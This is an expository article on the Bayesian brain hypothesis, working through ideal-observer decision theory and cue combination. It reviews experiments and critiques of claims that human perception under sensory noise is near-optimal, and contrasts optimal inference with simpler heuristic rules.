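# Evidence for the Bayesian brain hypothesis: how close human and animal decisions under sensory uncertainty come to optimal inference

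## What a Bayes-optimal decision is

According to the Bayesian brain hypothesis, brains weigh noisy and incomplete sensory evidence against prior expectations as Bayes's rule prescribes. Bayes's rule is a theorem of probability theory that gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. A driver in fog, for instance, sees the car ahead poorly but knows roughly how far apart cars usually travel. If the hypothesis is right, the driver's judgement of distance depends more on that knowledge as the fog thickens. Researchers test the idea mostly with simple tasks for which they can calculate the best possible performance, which they then compare with how people or animals perform.

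The idea dates back to the nineteenth century, when the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference. In his view, many different scenes could produce the same image in the eye, and the perceiver settles on a likely one without noticing any reasoning. In the 1950s and 1960s, signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions about faint signals in noise, led psychologists to routinely compare people's performance with a calculated optimum. In *The Bayesian brain*, Knill and Pouget (2004) pointed to growing evidence from behavioural experiments that human perceptual computations are "Bayes' optimal". The best-known of these experiments, by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks in 2002, concerned sight and touch. From this evidence, Knill and Pouget drew the "Bayesian coding hypothesis", that the brain represents sensory information as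 probability distributions, but they said that recordings from neurons bearing on it were almost non-existent.

### From a measurement to a decision

Suppose an observer has to judge an object's true position, s, along a line. Because the senses are noisy, the observer has only an internal measurement, x, which varies from trial to trial even when the object stays in the same place. Researchers usually assume that x follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on s, with a standard deviation σ that expresses the amount of noise.

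On any one trial the observer has a single value of x and does not know s. The likelihood, p(x | s), is how probable that measurement would be under each possible position, read as a function of the position. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each position before the measurement arrives. In a laboratory task the prior normally comes from how often the experimenter puts the object at each place. Bayes's rule multiplies the two:

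p(s | x) = p(x | s) · p(s) / p(x)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each position once the observer has combined prior and likelihood. The denominator is the same for every position and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

The observer still has to choose a response, and the best one depends on the loss function, which specifies how bad each response would be in each state of the world. Missing a tumour does more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan, so it makes sense for a radiologist to call a patient back even when the probability of a tumour is well below 50%. The optimal response is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of a response's losses in every state of the world, each multiplied by the posterior probability of that state. An ideal observer is a model that chooses this response on every trial, given the noise, the prior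 and the loss function. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, divide this process into likelihood, prior, cost function (another name for the loss function) and decision rule. The division is useful because a real observer can depart from the optimum through any one of these components.

### Estimating a position

The arithmetic is simplest when the prior is Gaussian too, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Prior and likelihood are then both exponentials of a squared distance, and multiplying them adds the exponents:

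−(x − s)² / 2σ² − (s − μ)² / 2τ²

This is a quadratic in s. Completing the square turns it into the exponent of a new Gaussian, which is the posterior. With J = 1/σ² for the reliability of the measurement and K = 1/τ² for the corresponding quantity of the prior, the result is

posterior mean = (J·x + K·μ) / (J + K)

posterior variance = 1 / (J + K)

For example, an observer might have a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and make a measurement of 5 with a noise standard deviation of 1. The precision (one over the variance) is then J = 1 for the measurement and K = 0.25 for the prior. The estimate is 5/1.25 = 4, and the posterior standard deviation is the square root of 0.8, or 0.89. The estimate lies a fifth of the way from the measurement to the prior mean, and the posterior standard deviation is smaller than that of either the prior or the noise.

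The posterior mean, 4, is the best response if the loss is the squared error. Since a Gaussian is symmetrical and has a single peak, 4 is also the best response if the loss is the absolute error, or if only an exact or nearly exact answer is rewarded. But if each unit of overestimation added three times as much loss as a unit of underestimation, the best response to the same posterior would drop to about 3.4.

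An optimal estimate of this kind is biased. Over many trials with the object at 5, the measurements average 5 and the estimates average 4. The chapter *The Bayesian brain* in the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* connects this bias with the central tendency effect, the long-known finding that people's judgements of line lengths or durations drift towards the middle of the range. The chapter also describes judgements that shift away from the expected value, such as the illusion that the smaller of two equally heavy objects is heavier. Despite the bias, shrinking the measurement towards 0 lowers the mean squared error in the example from 1 to 0.8. But for objects more than 3 units from the centre, about 13% of trials, the raw measurement is more accurate on average. A test that used only such objects would make the ideal observer look worse than one that reports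 the raw measurement.

### Choosing between two stimuli

Many experiments ask for a choice instead of an estimate. Let the stimulus be either −1 or +1, and let every error cost the same, so that the best policy is to pick whichever stimulus has the higher posterior probability. Dividing one posterior probability by the other removes p(x) and leaves the posterior odds:

p(+1 | x) / p(−1 | x) = [p(x | +1) / p(x | −1)] · [p(+1) / p(−1)]

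With Gaussian noise of the same size for both stimuli, the logarithm of the first bracket is a straight line in x. Setting the logarithm of the whole expression to zero and solving for x gives the boundary above which the observer should answer +1. Ma, Kording and Goldreich (2022), in *Bayesian Models of Perception and Action*, write it in a form equivalent to

boundary = m − (σ²/Δ) · ln[p(+1) / p(−1)]

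where m is the midpoint between the stimuli and Δ the distance between them. If both stimuli are equally common the logarithm is zero and the boundary sits at the midpoint. If +1 appears on 80% of trials and the noise is 1, the boundary moves from 0 to −½ · ln 4, or −0.69. A measurement of −0.3 lies closer to −1 and is nearly twice as probable under −1. The prior odds of four to one outweigh that, the posterior probability of +1 is 0.69, and +1 is the right answer.

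The table gives the accuracy of several boundaries in this task.

| Boundary | Correct when the stimulus is +1 | Correct when the stimulus is −1 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior ignored) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| −0.35 (half the optimal shift) | 91.1% | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| −0.69 (optimal) | 95.5% | 62.1% | 88.8% |
| −1.04 (one and a half times the shift) | 97.9% | 48.4% | 88.0% |
| None (always answer +1) | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

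Even the optimal observer is wrong on 11% of trials, and on well over a third of the trials with the rarer stimulus. The two stimuli produce overlapping ranges of measurements, and no decision rule based on the measurement can remove that overlap. "Optimal" therefore describes how well an observer uses the measurement, regardless of the measurement's quality. Doubling the noise lowers the best achievable accuracy to 81%. An observer with that much noise and a perfect decision rule is less accurate than one with the original noise who ignores the prior.

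Doubling the noise also moves the optimal boundary, from −0.69 to −2.77, because the prior should count for more when the evidence is weaker. An observer who kept the old boundary would get only 75% right. An observer's use of the optimal boundary in one condition is therefore little evidence of what they would do in another, and much of experimental design depends on this.

Unequal losses also move the boundary. Suppose the loss for wrongly answering +1 is four times the loss for wrongly answering −1. The optimal boundary in the original task then returns to 0, where it would be for an observer with equal losses who ignored the prior. Choices in that condition alone cannot distinguish the two observers, so the experimenter has to fix either the prior or the loss function independently before drawing conclusions about the other.

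### Combining two cues

A cue is one source of information about a quantity, such as sight or touch for the size of a block. Let the two cues give measurements x₁ and x₂ with noise σ₁ and σ₂, let the noise in one be independent of the noise in the other, and let the prior be flat, meaning that all sizes are equally probable beforehand. The posterior is then proportional to the product of two Gaussian likelihoods. The algebra is the same as before, with the second cue in the place of the prior:

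estimate = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, with w₁ = J₁/(J₁ + J₂) and w₂ = J₂/(J₁ + J₂)

variance of the estimate = 1 / (J₁ + J₂)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the reliabilities, 1/σ₁² and 1/σ₂². Reliability weighting gives each cue a weight in proportion to its reliability, and the reliability of the combined estimate is the sum of the two. Ma and colleagues compare this to a detective with two witnesses, one of whom was drunk at the time of the crime. A good detective listens to both but relies more on the sober one.

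Minimizing variance gives the same weights. Any weighted average of the two measurements, with weights w and 1 − w, has variance w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), which equals J₁/(J₁ + J₂). This derivation uses no prior, likelihood or posterior, and it does not require Gaussian noise. An observer could therefore learn the optimal weights just by finding which mix of sight and touch gives the least variable estimates.

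Combining two cues helps most when they are equally reliable, and even then the standard deviation is only 29% lower than with either cue alone. If the standard deviations are 1 for sight and 2 for touch, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined standard deviation is 0.89, only 11% lower than with sight alone.

These formulas rest on assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

- **Independent noise.** If the noise in the two cues had a correlation of 0.5 in the example just given, the optimal weight for touch would fall from 0.2 to zero. Ma and colleagues consider independence easier to justify for two different senses than for two cues within one sense, such as two visual cues to depth.
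- **Unbiased cues.** Averaging passes a share of any bias on to the estimate. If touch overestimated size by 3 units, the combined estimate would be off by 0.6 on average, and its mean squared error would be 1.16, against 1 for sight alone.
- **Gaussian noise and a flat prior.** With other noise distributions the posterior mean need not be a weighted average with fixed weights. A prior that is not flat acts as a further cue, and takes weight from the other two.
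- **A common source.** The observer must take both measurements to come from the same object. When that is in doubt, the optimal observer has to judge it first, a problem known as causal inference.

Rahnev and Denison list similar assumptions for perceptual decisions: Gaussian measurements, no influence from earlier trials, and an observer whose prior and loss function are the ones the experimenter had in mind. They acknowledge that these cannot hold in every experiment. An observer judged suboptimal may therefore have decided badly, or the experimenter may have made wrong assumptions about the task.

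### How close is close

Researchers who call behaviour near-optimal have used several different yardsticks, and the same observer can do well on one and badly on another.

The most common measure in cue combination is the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference that an observer reports correctly at a fixed rate. It is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so an experimenter can measure the thresholds T₁ and T₂ for each cue alone and predict the threshold for both together as √[T₁²T₂²/(T₁² + T₂²)]. This prediction is attractive because it has no adjustable parameters, but other strategies often produce similar thresholds. With single-cue thresholds of 1 and 2, an optimal observer should reach 0.89, and an observer who ignores the poorer cue reaches 1. An observer who gives the better cue a weight of 0.7 instead of the optimal 0.8 reaches 0.92, which few experiments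 could distinguish from the optimum.

Experimenters can check the weights more directly by introducing a small conflict between the cues that the observer does not notice. They need the conflict because, when both cues agree, the average estimate is correct whatever the weights are. If a block looks 52 mm high and feels 50 mm high, weights of 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for touch predict an average judgement of 51.6 mm. However, an observer who used only sight on 80% of trials and only touch on the rest would also average 51.6 mm. That observer's judgements would vary much more than if they had combined the cues, with a standard deviation of about 1.26 when the cues agree. Strong evidence for optimal combination therefore needs both the predicted weights and the predicted threshold.

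For choices, the natural measure of optimality is how much accuracy or reward an observer loses relative to the ideal observer. This measures the effect of mistakes, so it is an imprecise way to find out what the observer did. In the table above, someone who shifts the boundary only half as far as the prior warrants loses about one percentage point of accuracy. A statistical test on the boundary itself can lead to a different conclusion. Rahnev and Denison re-analysed an experiment in which 17 people judged the tilt of a grating in four sessions of 480 trials each, and found a statistically significant bias towards one answer in 57 of the 68 sessions. They also point out that individual biases can cancel, so a group average can be optimal when hardly any of its members are. However, a significant bias may reduce accuracy only slightly, and near-optimal accuracy is compatible with most people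 having the boundary in the wrong place.

The most demanding approach is model comparison. The researcher specifies the ideal observer and several rival models, fits each model's free parameters to a person's responses, and computes how probable those responses are under each model, with a penalty for extra parameters. Ma and colleagues recommend first testing the method on simulated data to confirm that it identifies the model that generated them. Model comparison uses every trial and can separate models that predict nearly the same accuracy. However, it only ranks the models, so an ideal observer that beats two weak competitors may still describe the data poorly.

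### Three separate claims

If an observer passes all these tests, its behaviour is near-optimal. Near-optimal behaviour does not imply that the procedure behind it uses Bayes's rule or that neurons represent probabilities, although both are often claimed alongside it.

In a 2012 review, *Organizing probabilistic models of perception*, Wei Ji Ma distinguished between optimal behaviour, Bayesian observers and probabilistic computation. Behaviour is optimal if it achieves the best possible performance in the task. An observer is Bayesian if it bases its decision on a posterior, even if its internal model of how states of the world produce measurements is wrong. A computation is probabilistic if it takes account of how uncertain the evidence is on each trial, whether or not it does so optimally.

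The two-choice task shows the differences between optimal, Bayesian and probabilistic computation. Someone who has found the boundary of −0.69 by trial and error and applies it mechanically decides optimally without computing a posterior. Someone who computes a posterior faithfully but wrongly believes that the stimuli are equally common is Bayesian, but gets 84% right instead of 89%. Someone who moves the boundary when the noise changes, but by the wrong amount, is making a probabilistic computation that is neither optimal nor, as far as anyone could show, Bayesian. Ma and colleagues report evidence for this last pattern in several visual tasks.

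Philosophers and psychologists often frame the same issue using three levels of explanation for information-processing systems, which the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what counts as a solution, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. A pocket calculator and an abacus can solve the same sum using different representations, steps and parts. According to *Bayesian Perception*, a critical analysis of the field, most Bayesian models of perception are benchmarks at the computational level, but when performance comes close to the benchmark, it is tempting to presume that the model also describes the algorithm.

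Behaviour can still provide evidence about the algorithm if the experiment changes the task in the right way. Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed a test called Bayesian transfer. An observer practises with two combinations of prior and noise, one after the other, and is then tested without feedback on the prior from one and the noise from the other. An observer who keeps track of priors and uncertainty separately can recombine them at once, whereas one who has memorised a boundary for each condition has to start learning again. Experiments that change the noise from trial to trial are common, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that few have varied prior and noise together. They still think transfer experiments are adequately answering the objection that people only behave "as if" they were Bayesian. They are more reserved about the neural claim, because neurons could carry out the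 same Bayesian computation in many, perhaps infinitely many, ways, and a physiologist cannot learn from a model of behaviour which of them to look for.

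## The view that perception is close to optimal

David Knill, Alexandre Pouget, Marc Ernst, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert are among the researchers who think that people perceive and move nearly as well as their noisy senses allow. In *Bayesian decision theory in sensorimotor control*, Körding and Wolpert (2006) reviewed experiments on movement and perception and concluded that behaviour is approximately Bayes-optimal over "a wide range of phenomena". They thought this made it likely that the brain has mechanisms for Bayesian computation. Knill and Pouget argued in *The Bayesian brain* that a brain can use sensory information efficiently only if it represents how uncertain that information is. Both pairs drew conclusions about the brain's procedures and neurons from evidence that was mostly about behaviour.

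The best of that evidence comes from predictions that the experimenter cannot adjust afterwards. A model with enough free parameters can fit almost any set of responses, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. In *A Bayesian view on multimodal cue integration*, Ernst (2006) stresses that cue combination avoids this problem because the noise measured in each sense alone fixes both the weights and the combined threshold in advance. If people gave touch a fixed weight of one half, or relied only on vision, the predictions would fail.

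In *Credo for optimality*, a reply to Rahnev and Denison's review, the psychologist Alan Stocker describes a more general advantage of assuming optimality. Researchers can write down a quantitative model of a new task before collecting any data, and can set its parameters using a task that the same participants have already done. In his view, no other general hypothesis about perception offers this, and "suboptimal" is not a rival hypothesis because it makes no specific predictions.

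### Sight and touch

Psychologists had long known that vision often dominates touch. In an experiment from the 1960s, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it appear rectangular, and vision almost entirely determined the shape they perceived. In judgements of roughness, however, the two senses count about equally. Ernst and Martin Banks proposed in 2002 that both results follow from a single rule, that the brain combines the senses so as to minimize the variance of the final estimate. Under this rule, whichever sense is more reliable for the property being judged will dominate.

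To test this, Ernst and Banks asked four people to judge the height of a horizontal ridge, which was 55 mm on average. Participants wore stereo glasses and saw the ridge as a pattern of random dots, reflected in a mirror that hid their right hand. Two force-feedback devices, one on the thumb and one on the index finger, pushed back when the fingers reached the simulated surface. Because the ridge was simulated, its visible height could differ from its felt height. They also varied the reliability of the image by displacing the dots at random in depth, over a range of 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 30 mm by which the ridge stood out from its background.

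They first tested each sense alone. Participants saw or felt two ridges in turn, for one second each, and reported which was taller. The discrimination threshold was the height difference at which participants correctly chose the taller ridge 84% of the time. Since every answer compares two noisy estimates, this threshold is √2 times the standard deviation of a single estimate. The threshold for touch was about 0.085 of the ridge's height, or 4.7 mm. For sight, it rose from 0.04 (2.2 mm) with a clean image to 0.2 (11 mm) at the highest noise level.

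The predictions require only these thresholds. The weight for sight should be the squared touch threshold divided by the sum of the two squared thresholds. With a clean image, that is 0.085²/(0.04² + 0.085²), or 0.82. The table gives the predictions for the lowest and highest noise levels, including the height that should seem equal to that of a ridge that looks 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high.

| | Clean image | 200% noise |
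|---|---|---|
| Threshold for sight alone | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Threshold for touch alone | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Predicted weight for sight | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Predicted apparent height of the 58/52 mm ridge | 56.9 mm | 52.9 mm |
| Predicted threshold for both together | 0.036 | 0.078 |

In the main experiment participants saw and felt both ridges at once. The visible and felt heights of one ridge differed by 0, 3 or 6 mm in either direction, while those of the other agreed. By varying the second ridge between 47 and 63 mm, Ernst and Banks found the height at which the two seemed equal, and from it they calculated the weight for sight:

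weight for sight = (matching height − felt height) / (visible height − felt height)

Participants matched the conflicting ridge to a height close to what they saw when the image was clean, and close to what they felt at the highest noise level. Ernst gives the predicted weights for the four noise levels as 0.78, 0.75, 0.48 and 0.16, calculated from the full data instead of the rounded thresholds, and reports that the measured matches corresponded well to them. The same people doing the same task thus shifted from relying mainly on sight to relying mainly on touch, and the measured noise predicted where the shift occurred.

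The combined thresholds also came close to the predictions at all four noise levels. The lowest and highest noise levels are weak tests because the predicted threshold is only 8 to 10% lower than that of the better sense alone. At 133% noise, sight and touch were almost equally reliable. A visual weight of 0.48 implies a combined threshold of about 0.061, more than a quarter below the threshold for either sense. This condition is the best evidence that people did not simply switch between sight and touch from trial to trial, since switching cannot lower the threshold below that of the better sense. Ernst describes the participants' performance as "indistinguishable from statistical optimality".

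In the main experiment, Ernst and Banks changed the noise level at random from trial to trial, so participants had to set the weight within the one second for which they saw and felt the ridge. With one noise level per session, they could have settled gradually on a weight that suited that session. They also could not have learned the weight from their mistakes during the experiment, because Ernst and Banks never told them whether they were right. The reliability of the image on each trial must therefore have affected the weight, through some feature of the image or of the neural response to it.

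Ernst and Banks did not conclude that the brain calculates a variance, and they described a scheme that would give vision and touch the right weights without any neuron representing those weights. In this scheme, neurons tuned to different heights respond to the image, other neurons respond to touch, and the brain multiplies the two patterns of activity point by point. A clear image produces a narrow peak of activity, so the product peaks near the visible height. A noisy image produces a broad hump, so the product peaks nearer the felt height.

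The experiment was influential but small, and its main results are averages over four people. The conflicts between the senses never exceeded 11% of the ridge's height, and no participant noticed them. Ernst and Banks expected that people might disregard one of the senses if the conflicts were larger, which simple reliability weighting does not allow.

### Sight and sound

If reliability determines which sense dominates, blurring an image enough should let hearing take over from sight. Alais and Burr (2004) tested this prediction in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, using the illusion that makes a ventriloquist's voice seem to come from the puppet. They suspected that vision usually dominates only because people locate things much better by eye than by ear, rather than because vision "captures" sound, which was the traditional explanation.

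Their participants saw faint blobs of light for 15 milliseconds and heard even briefer clicks, whose apparent direction depended on the delay between the two ears. They had to think of each blob and click as a single event, like a ball hitting the screen, and say which of two such events was further to the left. In one event the light and the sound were on opposite sides of the centre, each up to 5° from it, and in the other they were in the same place.

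For one participant, the standard deviation of the judgements was about 6° for clicks alone, about 1° for the smallest blobs and about 20° for the largest. The formula for reliability weighting therefore gives sight a weight of 0.97 with the small blobs and 0.08 with the large ones. If the light were 5° to the right and the sound 5° to the left, the event should seem to be 4.7° to the right with a small blob and 4.2° to the left with a large one. The results followed this pattern closely. The event seemed to be near the light with small blobs, near the sound with large ones and near the middle with intermediate ones. As in the ridge experiment, Alais and Burr calculated the predictions entirely from judgements of lights alone and sounds alone.

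The experiment helps to explain why people rarely notice sound capturing sight in daily life. The large blobs were about 60° wide, enough blur to make most scenes unrecognizable. The clicks were unusually hard to locate because they offered only one of the cues that the ears normally use. Alais and Burr estimated that with natural sounds, a blur of about 10° would be enough for sound to capture sight, which is still a severe distortion.

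The evidence on thresholds is less decisive. Alais and Burr tested six people with the blob size at which the visual and auditory thresholds were closest, because the predicted gain is largest there. On average, the mean of the two single-sense thresholds was 1.425 times the combined threshold, close to the predicted ratio of 1.414. Across the group, the combined threshold was also significantly lower than that of the better single sense (p = 0.01). But Alais and Burr count only two of the six people as significantly better with both senses than with their better one, and the p-values they list include 0.03 and 0.057. Nobody's threshold differed significantly from the prediction, but the measurement errors were large enough to hide a moderate departure.

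Alais and Burr tested three people over the whole range of blob sizes, and the predictions fitted best for Alais himself, who had the most practice. Of the other two, one did worse than predicted with the two largest blobs and one did worse with the smallest. Alais and Burr suggest that untrained people may need to learn to use a sense they do not normally rely on. They also acknowledge that another group had found that vision dominated more than its reliability warranted, though in a task that differed in several ways.

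In a later review, Alais and Burr (2019) still call reliability weighting an "excellent model" of how people combine the senses, provided the senses are first calibrated against each other.

### Learning a new prior

An observer can combine two cues optimally without using a prior. In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), Körding and Wolpert taught people an unfamiliar prior and tested whether they relied on it more when they could see less. The motor system suited this experiment because it remains adaptable throughout adult life.

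Ten people reached with their right index finger towards a target 20 cm away. A mirror hid the arm, and a cursor showed the finger's starting position. As soon as the finger moved, the cursor disappeared and the computer shifted it to the right by a distance that varied from trial to trial, following a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. To land the invisible cursor on the target, the person had to aim the same distance to the left of it.

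On most trials, participants glimpsed the shifted cursor for a tenth of a second halfway through the reach. It appeared as a single small dot on half of all trials, as a cloud of 25 dots with a standard deviation of 1 cm on a sixth, and as a cloud with a standard deviation of 2 cm on another sixth. On the remaining sixth it did not appear. Participants learned where the cursor had landed only on trials with the single dot. Each person made 2,000 reaches, of which Körding and Wolpert analysed the last 1,000. Afterwards all ten said they had been unaware of the shift, yet when they got no glimpse of the cursor they aimed 0.97 cm to the left on average, almost exactly the mean shift.

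Suppose that a participant senses a shift of 2 cm. The true shift might be 1.8 cm with a visual error of +0.2 cm, or 2.2 cm with an error of −0.2 cm. Both errors are equally probable, but under this prior a shift of 1.8 cm is about five times as common as one of 2.2 cm. The best estimate is therefore below 2 cm, and the blurrier the glimpse, the closer the estimate should be to 1 cm. With noise σ and a prior standard deviation τ of 0.5 cm, the cursor should on average miss the target by

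average miss = σ² / (σ² + τ²) · (true shift − 1 cm)

For the Bayesian strategy, a plot of the average miss against the true shift is a straight line that crosses zero at 1 cm and becomes steeper as σ grows. Körding and Wolpert compared this strategy with two others. Participants might correct fully for the shift they sensed, in which case blur would make their reaches more variable but leave the average miss at zero. Or they might learn by trial and error a fixed rule that converts the sensed position into a correction. Since participants saw their final errors only on single-dot trials, they could learn such a rule only there and would have to apply it unchanged to the clouds. The slope would then be the same at every level of blur.

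The table shows the slopes these strategies predict. The Bayesian row uses the noise levels Körding and Wolpert inferred for the three kinds of feedback (0.36, 0.67 and 0.8 cm). The measured slopes come from Duffy, Igan and colleagues' (2021) re-analysis of the original data, *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*.

| Strategy | Single dot | Small cloud | Large cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
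| Correct fully for the sensed shift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apply one learned rule | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Weigh the feedback against the prior | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Measured | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The slope increased significantly at each step from the single dot to no feedback, where it was 1.02. Neither full correction nor a single learned rule explains this increase. With the largest cloud, the Bayesian strategy of using the prior would reduce the mean squared error of the estimated shift to 0.18 cm², from 0.64 cm² under full correction.

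The close match between the last two rows is weaker evidence of optimality than it looks, because Körding and Wolpert did not measure visual noise in a separate task. They inferred it from the slopes themselves by assuming that people were Bayesian. The experiment tests only the order of the slopes and the point where the lines cross zero, and both came out as predicted. Körding and Wolpert described the match with Bayesian integration as qualitative. They explained that a quantitative test of optimality would require measuring sensory uncertainty before any prior had influenced it, which is hard because even a newcomer to the task brings some prior.

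To tell whether people judged the feedback's uncertainty correctly, we need to compare the inferred noise with how precisely someone could locate the centre of the cloud. Averaging 25 dots reduces the error to 0.2 cm for the small cloud and 0.4 cm for the large one. Combined with the 0.36 cm of noise in the single-dot condition, that gives an ideal observer an uncertainty of 0.41 and 0.54 cm. The inferred noise was higher, at 0.67 and 0.8 cm, so by this standard people relied on the clouds too little, perhaps because they could not take in all the dots in a tenth of a second. They seem to have underestimated the uncertainty, especially for the larger cloud, only if the inferred noise is compared with the clouds' standard deviations of 1 and 2 cm. The experiment cannot show whether people misjudged their uncertainty or really were that uncertain.

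Körding and Wolpert also worked backwards from each person's errors to the prior that would explain them. At the peak of the posterior, the slopes of the log prior and the log likelihood cancel. The distance between the sensed and the estimated shift, divided by σ², therefore gives the slope of the log prior at that point, and summing these slopes across all shifts recovers the whole curve. The recovered priors resembled the true one in all ten people. The same inferred noise determines the width of the recovered prior, so only its position and shape are informative.

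A further experiment used a more complicated prior. Six new participants made 4,000 reaches over two days, with shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart, one on each side of zero. With this prior, a Bayesian observer's estimates follow a curve. If the visual noise were 1 cm, for example, a sensed shift of 0.25 cm to the right would make the right-hand cluster more probable and raise the best estimate to about 0.66 cm. A sensed shift of 3 cm would lie beyond the cluster, so the best estimate would be smaller, at 2.2 cm. The participants' errors had the predicted curved shape, and the best fit to their responses put the prior's two peaks 4.8 cm apart, with a standard error of 0.8 cm. But to speed up learning, Körding and Wolpert used a single level of blur and showed the final error on every trial. Participants could therefore have learned the curve as a fixed rule, an explanation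 that the first experiment had been designed to rule out.

Duffy and colleagues also dispute the conclusions of the first experiment. They point out that people who repeated the last shift they had seen would also aim 1 cm to the left on average, without having learned any distribution. In the trials without feedback, they found that the aim moved by 0.29 cm for every centimetre of difference in the last visible shift, but did not depend detectably on the average of all earlier shifts. This is good evidence that people gave recent trials too much weight, since an ideal observer would weight hundreds of past trials equally, but it is weak evidence that they had not learned the mean. The running average hardly changes after so many trials, and the estimate of its effect has a standard error of 0.90, too large to distinguish no learning from perfect learning. People who only copied the last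 shift would also have moved their aim by a full centimetre for every centimetre of difference, not 0.29 cm.

Duffy and colleagues also argue that people were more sensitive to the clouds than to the single dot. They calculated where the cursor would have landed if the glimpse had been accurate, and found that this position changed by 0.32 cm per centimetre of feedback with the single dot, 0.44 cm with the small cloud and 0.48 cm with the large one. But if someone made full use of the feedback, the calculated position would always be on the target, so the change would be zero. The larger changes therefore seem to mean that people used the clouds less than the dot, as the Bayesian account predicts.

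### Why evolution might produce near-optimal perception

Proponents of the optimal view also have a theoretical reason to expect such results. Animals that misjudge distances or misplace their feet get less food, suffer more injuries and are likely to leave fewer offspring. If differences in how well animals use sensory information are partly heritable, natural selection should favour those that use it better. Stocker says that the assumption of optimality follows directly from the theory of evolution. A common supporting premise is that perceptual estimates nearer the truth are generally more useful than those further from it, as William Geisler and Randy Diehl wrote in a passage that Hoffman and Singh (2012) quote.

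The argument applies best to tasks that animals have faced often and for a very long time, such as controlling a limb or locating a sound. Our ancestors did not face laboratory tasks such as judging ridges made of random dots or steering an invisible cursor. For these tasks, the argument also depends on evolution having produced either a general ability to weigh information by its reliability or a capacity to learn this within a lifetime. People in Körding and Wolpert's experiments learned over two days or in a single session, which suggests that people do acquire new priors quickly, whatever the mechanism.

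Even for ancient tasks, we cannot tell from this argument how close to optimal perception should be. Selection acts on survival and reproduction, so the relevant loss function may differ from the squared error used in an experiment. An animal that treats every rustle as a predator will often be wrong but may still be better off. Neural tissue also uses energy, and a small gain in accuracy may not be worth the extra energy. Selection might be very weak against an error that reduces performance as little as the half-sized boundary shift in the two-choice task described earlier.

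Stocker responds by including such costs and limits in the definition of the optimum. He distinguishes an ideal observer, limited only by the information in the stimulus, from an optimal observer, which also has limits of its own. His example is the perception of orientation. People's judgements are often biased away from the most common orientations, whereas a standard Bayesian observer's estimates would be biased towards them. Stocker and his colleague Xue-Xin Wei added the assumption that the brain has limited resources for representing orientation and uses them efficiently. The bias away from common orientations was optimal in their model, which also led them to a previously unknown relationship between perceptual biases and discrimination thresholds. This new prediction supports the approach better than the model's fit to the known bias does, because almost any behaviour can be called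 optimal under suitably chosen constraints.

In *Bayesian decision theory in sensorimotor control*, Körding and Wolpert report that people paid for accurate movements quickly learn to move in ways that maximize their winnings, but that this optimality breaks down as the task becomes more complex.

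## The view that simple rules imitate the optimum

An observer can come close to the optimum without computing a posterior. In many tasks a simple decision rule, or heuristic, is so nearly as accurate as the optimal one that an experimenter who measures only performance could mistake its user for an ideal observer. *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) cites Janetos and Cole (1981), who described two tasks in which animals did about as well as an optimal algorithm, but pointed out that a very simple behavioural rule would have done about as well in both.

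Simple rules also spare the brain a great deal of learning. Nakayama and Shimojo argued in 1992 that even for many simple visual tasks, the prior would have to contain an impossible amount of information. Maloney later counted the possible states of the world in the task of judging a surface's shape from its shading, and concluded that there were too many to learn from experience or represent in neurons. This is a good argument against exact priors, but a rough prior may need very little storage, as with a Gaussian, which takes only two numbers.

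### The rival rules

The table lists the main rivals as procedures. As before, x₁ and x₂ are the measurements from two cues, and x is the measurement when there is only one cue.

| Rule | What the observer does on each trial |
|---|---|
| Best cue | Reports the measurement from the more reliable cue and ignores the other |
| Plain averaging | Reports (x₁ + x₂)/2, however reliable each cue is |
| Switching between cues | Reports x₁ with probability p, and otherwise x₂ |
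| Switching between prior and evidence | Reports x with probability p, and otherwise the prior mean |
| Running average | Mixes x in fixed proportions with a remembered value m, then moves m a fixed fraction of the way towards the true value |
| Learned table | Gives the response stored for this measurement, then moves the stored response a little towards the correct one |
| Discounting outliers | Averages x₁ and x₂ if they differ by less than a fixed limit, and otherwise drops the less trusted one |

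In *Bayesian Alternation during Tactile Augmentation*, Goeke, Planera and colleagues (2016) tested people wearing an unfamiliar vibrating belt that signalled how far their chair had turned. Both the best-cue rule and switching predicted people's thresholds better than optimal integration did.

### How little the rules lose

Suppose one cue has a noise standard deviation of 1 and the other has r, where r is at least 1. The optimal combination then has a standard deviation of r/√(1 + r²). The best-cue rule has a standard deviation of 1, and plain averaging has one of √(1 + r²)/2. Dividing each by the optimum gives

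best cue: √(1 + 1/r²)

plain averaging: (1 + r²)/(2r)

| Noise ratio r | Best cue, relative to the optimum | Plain averaging, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 1.31 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.67 |

These differences are even smaller when measured as the percentage of correct answers. For a size difference that the ideal observer judges correctly 84% of the time, someone who uses only the better cue is right 81% of the time when r is 2 and 83% when r is 3.

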